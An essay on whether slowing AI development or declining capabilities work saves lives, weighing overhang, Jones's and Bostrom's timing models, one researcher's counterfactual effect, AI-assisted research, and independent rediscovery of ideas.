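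There is little historical evidence that technological progress rebounds after a pause. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The nearest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though not quite back to the old trend. Optical cables did return to trend after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause. After the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, people drank less than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

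The same survey suggests that rebounds are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists, and the industry that opposed it has become weaker. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments combining DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Investors and students would also move to other fields during a long ban. Chips would probably improve more slowly too, because AI companies are among the chipmakers' most important customers.

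A commenter on the AI Impacts survey gave a good reason not to rely too much on these precedents. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. The jet car fits this explanation, since its crucial part came from another industry. Overhang is therefore possible, but only if the restriction ends abruptly and there is enough computing power to make up for lost experience. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that overhang is a second-order effect of slowing down, so anyone who thinks the rebound outweighs the direct slowdown should have to show why.

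Policymakers could also avoid much of the problem by setting a limit on training runs that rises a little each year, which would release the extra computing power gradually. AI Impacts recommends either such a limit or safety checks on individual runs, rather than a fixed ban. The argument is mainly a reason to avoid one kind of pause. It is a much weaker reason to do capabilities work in general, because when companies already use almost all the chips they can get, another researcher has little idle computing power to use up.

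### Counting the people who die while the world waits

Roughly 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill everyone, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

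In general, let m be the share of people who die in a year, f the fraction of those deaths that AI would prevent, and p the risk of extinction that remains after the delay. People who die during the wait would have been saved only if AI had turned out well, so the delay has to lower the risk by more than

f × m × (1 − p).

If extinction also deprives future people of their lives, the threshold falls again, because the damage from extinction grows while the number of people who die during the wait stays the same. Each row after the first in the table below changes one assumption.

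| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and the remaining risk is close to zero | 0.73 percentage points |
| A 20 percent risk of extinction remains | 0.58 |
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 |
| Preventing a death adds 10 years of life, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.18 |
| Extinction also costs nine future lives for every person now alive | 0.07 |

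The most important factor here is how quickly the risk falls with time. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent and thinks ten years of work would cut it to 10 percent expects it to fall by two percentage points a year, and should favour delay even on the assumptions of the first row. Someone who expects no such decline should want AGI now, if only people alive today count and never building it is not an option.

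### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year it runs. He calls these figures illustrative. Judging by what people in the United States will pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life there is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, and under Jones's rule the AI should run until it reaches 10, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. After that, the extra consumption no longer justifies the risk to people's lives.

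How long the AI should run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The AI should then run for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, despite a one in three chance that it kills everyone in that time. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, which people soon approach, so the AI should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk is only 5, and the AI should not run at all for either value of γ.

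In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, δ. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), where U is total welfare, with the future discounted. The table gives the highest acceptable δ. In the mortality columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
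|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is not worth much risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer life greatly increases the risk worth taking, because it is measured in the same units as extinction. A person who would otherwise die of cancer can rationally accept some risk of dying from AI.

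Without medical progress, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent, for infinite consumption and a γ of 3, but with mortality halved it raises it to 91 percent. This version keeps the number of births per person fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that a milder result holds without that assumption. If a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

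This seems to contradict the break-even table, where counting future people makes delay more attractive. The results differ because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and never adopting it would deny future generations their long lives. If the choice is between AGI this year and AGI next year, nearly all of them get the benefits either way, and they mainly need humanity to survive. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of waiting while safety improves. The models also treat the certain death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and he notes that many people think extinction is worse. His figures are therefore a poor guide to a pause, though they show how much the results depend on medicine.

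### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that every year of delay loses some of them. He nevertheless concluded that standard utilitarians should try to make technological development safe rather than fast. If the universe's resources will last a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, which is worth ten million years of delay.

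Waiting also carries some risk, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk, because they also face death from ordinary causes.

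In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building a superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if AI reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it now would therefore raise their life expectancy if the risk of extinction, x, is below about 97 percent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

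So far the choice is now or never. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work reduces the danger. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19 percent. If the risk halves every year, the wait is just under four years. If it falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too slowly. Long delays are best only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

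The value of m₀ overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom set it at one in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. The current rate is about 0.75 percent, less than a third of his figure. With that rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk is near 6 percent instead of 19. That threshold is somewhat too low for long waits, during which today's population would grow older, but it is more accurate for the next few years.

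In a later version of the model, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Safety progress would be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. Under many of his settings, the best plan is to develop AGI sooner than would otherwise happen and then hold it back for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is the strongest form of the claim that researchers need capable models, but it depends on a schedule of safety progress that Bostrom assumed and nobody has observed.

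The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper in favour of speed even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. Another objection is that the calculation counts only expected years of life. By that measure, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch, so the 97 percent limit can't be read as a level of risk that society ought to tolerate.

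Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his overall verdict. In a note at the head of the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to analyse extinction risk from an impersonal point of view, but left that for future work. His 2003 and 2026 answers differ mainly because they count different people. Anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations should stay close to the 2003 answer. For those who count only the living, the 2026 answer is a serious argument against delays of several decades, but a much weaker one against delays of a few years.

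Even on its own terms, the 2026 paper supports speeding up only if somebody can stop at the right moment. A developer that hurries to AGI and releases it immediately gets none of the safety windfall. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading company to use up its own lead, but he estimates that current leads are a few months. After that, the company would have to launch or be overtaken unless its rivals agreed to stop too.

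## How much one person's work changes the outcome

Bostrom's calculations are about when AGI should arrive, which almost nobody gets to decide. An engineer with an offer from a frontier company decides only whether to add one person's work to an effort that already involves thousands. For each year of work, a rough estimate of what that decision changes is

effect = (share of the field's progress) × (1 − replaceability) × (value of the whole field arriving a year earlier).

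The share is the part of a year's progress that one person supplies. Replaceability is the fraction of that person's work that others would do if the person did not. The product of the first two factors is how many years sooner AGI arrives because of that person. The last factor may be negative.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 equally productive people do all the work that advances the AI frontier, and that others would make up 80 percent of the work lost if any one of them left. One person's work for a year then brings progress forward by 1/10,000 × 0.2 = 1/50,000 of a year, or about 10.5 minutes.

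Suppose also that delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, preventing 80 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. AI arriving 10.5 minutes early would then cause 80 million ÷ 50,000 = 1,600 expected deaths. If AI would prevent all of the 60 million deaths that occur each year, its earlier arrival would also prevent 1,200 deaths, so the year's work would cause 400 expected deaths on balance. If a year's delay would cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the work would cause 800 expected deaths and still prevent 1,200, saving 400 lives on balance.

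The table repeats the calculation for people whose work makes more or less difference.

| Share of progress | Replaceability | AGI arrives earlier by | Net lives, if a year's delay cuts the risk by 1 point | Net lives, if it cuts the risk by half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 1 minute | −40 | +40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 10.5 minutes | −400 | +400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 53 minutes | −2,000 | +2,000 |
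| 1 in 100 | 20% | 2.9 days | −160,000 | +160,000 |

The effect is 4,000 times larger in the bottom row than in the top row, but its sign is the same throughout, because the sign depends only on the value of a year's delay. A researcher who says that one person's part is too small to matter may be right about the size of the effect, but the size is not evidence about whether the effect is good or bad.

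Equal shares are unrealistic in two ways. Some researchers contribute far more than others, so most people contribute less than the average. Progress also depends on computing power. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on how much faster capabilities could advance. If the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.4 (another invented figure), losing a fifth of them would slow the field by about 9 percent rather than 20. One more researcher would then add only 0.4 of an average share, and the 10.5 minutes would become about four.

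*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives a comparable estimate for safety work: one extra career would lower existential risk by 49 millionths. It assumes that a field of 100,000 people could cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic, so a newcomer's effect is inversely proportional to the size of the field. In the worked example, a year of capabilities work raises the risk of extinction by 0.2 millionths, so a 30-year career raises it by 6 millionths. On these figures, someone able to do either job would do about eight times as much good by joining the safety field as by merely staying out of the capabilities field. If the safety field were ten times as large, a safety career would lower the risk by only about 5 millionths, and the two careers would matter about equally.

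### When nobody else would do the same work

The 80 percent in the example is a guess, and nobody has measured the real figure for frontier AI. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's counterfactual effect is smaller than 100 lives. William MacAskill (2014), one of the charity's founders, argues that this matters even to people who reject consequentialism (the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong), because every moral theory should treat making a difference as important.

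By 2015, however, 80,000 Hours was putting less weight on replaceability. One reason was that skilled jobs often stay unfilled when the best candidate says no, because there is no suitable substitute. This is most likely in specialised work. A company can easily find another competent programmer, but it may have nobody else who can work out why a very large training run keeps failing.

The effect of turning down a job depends partly on what the replacement would otherwise have done. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and the worker's replacement, because the replacement leaves a gap that another person may fill, and so on down a chain. Suppose Ana turns down a capabilities job at a frontier company and Ben takes it. If Ben would otherwise have designed medical software, Ana's refusal barely reduces the work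 done at the frontier. If he would have worked for a rival frontier company, the rival is now one person short, and the effect on the field depends on whether it can find someone else. If he would have done safety research, Ana's refusal has moved him from safety to capabilities, which is worse than if she had taken the job, unless she takes his place in safety research.

Ben may also have different values. He might report a fault that Ana would have ignored, or ignore one she would have reported. The formula leaves out such differences because they affect what people do with AI as well as when it arrives. They can change whether the overall effect is harmful or beneficial, but only if the job gives its holder some influence over decisions that affect safety. Someone who keeps a cluster of chips running usually has little such influence.

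Wages and hiring respond too. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* starts from the textbook labour market, with many firms and many workers of similar skill. When one more person offers to work, pay falls very slightly, a few people at the margin go elsewhere and firms hire a little more. The newcomer therefore displaces a fraction of a worker:

replaceability = elasticity of supply ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand).

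The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the number of jobs falls. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, replaceability is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. If the two elasticities are equal, replaceability is 50 percent, and a year's work in the earlier example brings AGI 26 minutes closer instead of 10.5. Hiring at the frontier differs from the textbook model because only a handful of companies compete for the best-known researchers.

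TW123, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests judging research partly by whether the market, the government or social status already rewards it enough. This is a rough test of replaceability, because other people will usually do work that pays well and brings prestige. By this test, capabilities work is more replaceable than most safety research. But a company may also pay someone very highly because it can't find a substitute, so the test is least reliable for the star researchers who affect progress most.

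None of this means that a researcher is completely replaceable. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, accepts counterfactual reasoning in general but calls this use of it "highly suspect". In the comments, Todd agreed that people often misuse it by arguing that someone in a harmful career does no harm on balance because somebody else would have taken the job. That follows only if replaceability is exactly 100 percent. At 98 percent, the researcher in the table still causes 40 expected deaths a year if faster progress is bad.

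### Whether such a small contribution counts at all

Some people would answer that one researcher among 10,000 makes no difference. Philosophers call this the inefficacy argument. As Mattias Gunnemyr puts it in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), many acts together make things worse but no single act affects the outcome, so nobody has an outcome-related reason to refrain.

Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought most people would not take it very seriously in concrete cases, but that it was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts wholly by their consequences. He also separated several claims that people tend to confuse, including "someone else will do it", which is about replaceability, and "it is only a drop in the ocean", which is about size. The second is often an illusion, because a contribution can look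 tiny beside the whole problem and still be large in itself. For example, the 10.5 minutes are a very small part of a year, but at 60 million deaths a year, about 114 people die every minute.

In Glover's best-known case, 100 bandits raid a village at lunchtime. If each takes one villager's plate of 100 beans, each leaves somebody hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every plate, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, when it takes 100 such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. He did not extend this to cases with an absolute threshold, such as an election, where extra votes for a candidate who has already won achieve nothing. Applying the principle to AI research therefore requires knowing whether progress accumulates with each contribution or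 depends on thresholds.

Derek Parfit, in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), rejected the view that each person's effect is an equal share of what the group does. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives an example of the kind Parfit used. Five people save 25 lives together, although four would have been enough. The fifth person adds nothing, and should instead save a different person who will otherwise die. But on the share view each of the five has saved five people, so the fifth could feel justified in helping the group.

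The formula above starts with a share, so it has the same flaw unless replaceability corrects it. If ten engineers do a job that any nine of them could finish on the same day, each has a share of one tenth and a replaceability of 100 percent, and the formula correctly gives zero.

Parfit also thought it a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts, because an act may be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. Kagan doubts that this tells an individual what to do. Even if 10,000 researchers together ought to slow down, it is unclear how that gives any one of them a duty to slow down while the others carry on. The remaining mistakes Parfit identified are ignoring small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects, and anyone who dismisses 10.5 minutes as nothing risks making at least one of them.

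Kagan thinks that consequentialists need neither shares nor group duties. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference to how many chickens farmers raise, but a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken ordered. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have done the same if any one of them had stayed at home. If they buy exactly 75, he orders a third crate, which any one of them could have prevented by staying at home.

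Progress in AI often comes in similar jumps. A company might begin its next big training run only when its researchers have found enough improvements to justify the expense. Most improvements would not change the starting date, but a few would bring it forward by months. A 1 in 12,500 chance of bringing AGI forward by three months has the same expected effect as bringing it forward by 10.5 minutes for certain. Kagan's reasoning therefore supports using the average, even though hardly any researcher moves the date by close to that amount.

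The reasoning fails for someone who knows where the threshold is. A customer who knew for certain that 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the 67th without affecting any order, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection. Similarly, if an engineer knows that a training run can't start until a data centre opens in June, and that the team will be ready in April, extra work won't make the run start earlier, though it may still make the finished model better.

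Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this kind of knowledge is common. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. Kagan's method seems to give each buyer about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more T-shirts to be printed. But sales never come near 18,000, so the chance is far smaller and the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is almost zero. Real supply chains also contain slack. Supermarkets throw meat away, and ranchers usually raise as many cattle as they can afford, despite small changes in the price of beef. Budolfson concludes that an individual's expected effect can be much smaller than the average effect, and that no general argument can settle the matter without facts about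 how the system works.

This is a sound objection to assuming the average is correct, but it is weaker for research than for shopping. Richard's unsold T-shirts fall apart after a month, so he starts each month with no stock. If they lasted, every sale would bring his next print run a little closer, and in the long run he would print about one T-shirt for each one he sold. Most research results do last. A training method discovered in March is still useful in June, even if it arrived too late for the model the company released in April.

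Research effort can be wasted when two teams make the same discovery, an experiment never gets the chips it needs, or a new method makes last year's improvements useless. This waste reduces the expected effect of an extra researcher, but doesn't bring it close to zero unless nearly all of the extra work is wasted. Knowledge of the threshold can also raise the estimate. For example, someone who is the only person able to repair a stalled training run probably knows that their effect is far above average.

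Budolfson also points out a problem with judging people only by the difference they make. On this view, factory farms could make it harmless to buy their products by deliberately producing more waste, because each customer would then have no effect on the number of animals. An AI company could likewise make its employees' work harmless by hiring a spare for every post. No one person's departure would then slow the company down, though it would be moving at least as fast as before. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, raises the worry that people would use specious claims of making no difference to excuse terrible behaviour. A well-paid researcher has an obvious motive to overestimate how easily the company could do without them.

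All this assumes that there are thresholds. Kagan's hardest case has a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. One switch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but all of them together cause agony. Kagan replies that the case is impossible as described. Asked whether they are in pain, the victim says "no" with no switches on and "yes" with all of them on, so the answer must change somewhere, and at that point a single switch has made a perceptible difference. In a 2011 paper, Julia Nefsky disputed that every collective harm contains such a threshold. One difficulty is that "in pain" is vague, like "bald", so the victim's answer may change at a switch that doesn't make the pain worse.

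This objection matters less for AI research than Budolfson's does. Training runs start on particular days, and deaths can be counted. The state of safety research is vaguer, because there is no exact moment at which researchers begin to understand a model well enough. But the calculation works as long as each extra day of preparation slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe, and that probability can fall gradually even if nobody can say exactly when preparation is sufficient.

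### How far progress still depends on people

The worked example attributes all the progress to people, although AI systems now do some of the work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent said AI had increased their output about fourfold.

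Anthropic itself says that these figures probably overstate the gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. There is also reason to distrust the survey, because people can badly misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) notes that in its early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. That study tested much older tools, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now.

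The most detailed evidence about a whole company comes from October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new flagship model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components with humans still involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the figures behind these findings. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, and the share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems.

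Google DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30 percent faster than the previous rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with anything from no acceleration to a substantial one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI. The assessment drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

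People at the same company were already describing the situation differently. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at about the same time that Gemini models were helping to create their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, went further in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models and that people would keep oversight of the process, according to Barkha Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development.

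The two accounts may both be correct. The October report covered the period up to Argon, and Google released further models, including Neon in November, before the interview. AI can also contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the overall pace, if the remaining work by people and computers takes as long as before. The report was based on measurements, though, while neither account of the interview gives any for Kavukcuoglu's claim, which he made while discussing how Google had caught up with its rivals. The evidence up to October therefore still favours the view that AI had changed how researchers work more than how fast the field moves. That may change, as the iXBT article also mentions a Gladstone AI report in which interviewees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months unless governments intervened.

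If AI makes all 10,000 researchers four times as productive, each still supplies one ten-thousandth of the year's progress, so the 10.5-minute figure doesn't change. If AI systems working without direction produced half of all progress, each person's share would halve. Influence would also vary more between jobs. Someone who writes code that a model could write would be easy to replace, while someone who chooses which experiments thousands of AI agents run may have more influence than any researcher had before.

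How much sooner AGI arrives also depends on what causes any later acceleration. If progress speeds up because better AI builds better AI, a field that is 10.5 minutes ahead today will reach AGI 10.5 minutes sooner. If progress becomes four times as fast because new data centres open on fixed dates, the field could later do the same work in a quarter of the time, so doing it now brings AGI only about 2.6 minutes closer. Kavukcuoglu's account of Google's progress fits the first case better, and the October report's explanation of Argon fits the second.

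## Theoretical advances that others turn into more capable systems

The 10.5 minutes in the worked example apply to an average researcher whose work goes more or less directly into frontier systems. Averages are not very informative about theorists, because most theoretical results never affect a commercial model and a very few end up in all of them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a theorist has an idea that would speed up the whole field by 5 percent, that frontier companies have a 1 percent chance of ever adopting it, and that nobody else would have thought of it for another four years. If companies adopt it, four years of faster progress would put the field ahead by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 years, or 73 days. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance of adoption gives an expected speedup of about 17.5 hours, a hundred times the 10.5 minutes. If the chance of adoption is only 1 in 10,000, the expected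 speedup is 10.5 minutes again. The theorist rarely knows which probability is closer to the truth.

The long delay between theory and use lowers the expected harm, because a result that needs fifteen years of further work can't hasten an AGI that arrives in five. The delay also gives safety researchers time to prepare. But it makes it harder for theorists to foresee how others will use their work, and so to avoid contributing to harmful uses.

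Any company can use a published idea, including the most careless, so publication shortens any lead that the front-runner might have used to work more cautiously. Publication also gives the idea to academics and small safety groups that could not have afforded to discover it themselves.

Finally, nobody can take back a published idea, such as a theorem, or choose who applies it, whereas OpenAI could cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This is an advantage when the idea is protective. For example, a company that dislikes the results of a good published test for hidden aims cannot withdraw the test.

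### Two paths from idea to frontier

Nearly all current AI systems learn by backpropagation. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training program works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how much each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) contributed to the error. It can then adjust all the weights together. Testing each weight separately would take a billion trials for a network with a billion weights, whereas working backwards takes only a few times as much computation as producing the answer.

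Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, set out the core of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and he didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied the method to them in a 1982 paper, and Yann LeCun and David Parker each described their own versions in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that networks trained this way form useful internal representations. They thought the procedure was an implausible model of the brain and suggested looking for a more plausible one.

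Until 2012, computers were too slow and datasets too small for anyone to see how well the method could work. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, with a network they had trained on two graphics processors. They wrote that they could improve their results just by waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets.

The attention mechanism similarly went from a translation program to ChatGPT in about eight years. Translation programs used to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they handled long sentences poorly. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a program that could look back at the original words and weigh how much each mattered for the next word of the translation. In June 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network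 that relied on attention alone and didn't have to read words in order. Processors could therefore work on all the words of a training text at once, which made much larger models practical. OpenAI used the transformer to build its first GPT model in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

Nobody in 1970 could have foreseen any of this from a thesis about rounding errors. In 1986 a well-informed reader might have expected neural networks to become useful eventually, and by 2012 the winners of the contest were predicting further gains themselves. The foreseeable result of the 2014 paper was better translation, so even someone with Bengio's present worries about AI would have had little reason to hold it back at the time. The Google team planned to extend the transformer to images, sound and video, so its generality was foreseeable by 2017, though not its extent, which became much clearer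 with GPT-3 in 2020, three years after the design was published.

In both cases, the danger became easy to see only after the idea was public. A rule against publishing dangerous theory would not have prevented either publication unless it had also blocked a lot of harmless work.

### Whether somebody else would have had the idea

When Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This is close to literally true of backpropagation, which several other people had also developed. A month after Bahdanau's paper on attention, researchers at DeepMind published a network that used a similar mechanism to look things up in a memory.

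The best-known evidence that such coincidences are normal is a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, which lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was bound to come once railways and electric motors existed.

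Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that only those made once need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* includes his example of Henry Cavendish, who died with many discoveries unpublished that others made again. Merton (1963) added that scholars of all kinds, including Marxists and anti-Marxists, had repeatedly noticed multiple discovery, making the observation itself an example of it.

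Lists like these show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that estimate its frequency.

| Evidence | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
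| Pairs of papers that others habitually cite together | 0.03%, probably too low |
| Disputes over who invented something first, US patents, 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The figures vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Michaël Bikard compiled the 10,927 pairs of papers behind the fourth row. He explains in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that users of his data can choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins.

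Clancy then asks how long an idea would stay undiscovered if its author dropped it. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that somebody else publishes it, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people. Among the protein structures, the most popular group received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10 percent, which Clancy assumes rather than measures, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12 percent.

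Twenty years is too long a period to consider for anyone who expects AGI soon. An idea with a 10 percent chance of being found each year has a 73 percent chance of remaining unfound after three years, compared with about 13 percent if the yearly chance is 50 percent. Withholding an important idea could therefore make a difference even if someone else would certainly find it eventually, provided that AGI is only a few years away and the idea would have hastened it.

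History also has a few natural experiments in which two scientific communities lost touch, and they show that even good ideas can stay on one side of a border for decades. During the First World War, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent from its pre-war level, and the two sides' research topics diverged. When Soviet mathematics opened up around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, because Soviet colleagues had already done a lot of work on such problems.

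Clancy concludes that the main ideas in human knowledge would eventually be rediscovered if they were lost, but that many of the smaller ones would not. The least replaceable ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. This makes it hard for theorists to avoid doing harm. Other people are probably close to any idea that is plainly important to AI, and a theorist with an idea that nobody else would find for decades probably can't see why it matters.

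### A method that people found twice and models missed

Modern AI research is more crowded than most of the fields in these studies, and its ideas can stop being secret very quickly. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck, Behric et al., January 2026) introduced a training method called SDPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little more than a score for its finished answer. Under SDPO, the model also receives the error messages its program produced, or a correct answer from another of its attempts. It uses this hint to reassess each step of its original answer, and is then trained to make the better choices without the hint. On a set of programming problems, a small model scored 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with a standard method. The advantage was greater for larger models.

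Jonas Hübotter began the project in the summer of 2025. In the same month that his team published, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described a method in which a model also acts as its own teacher, but with a worked solution as the hint instead of an error message. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a later review, calls the two "the same machinery". Both teams were building on an idea from 2022. Without Hübotter's team, the field would still have had a method similar to SDPO, and somebody might soon have tried it with error messages.

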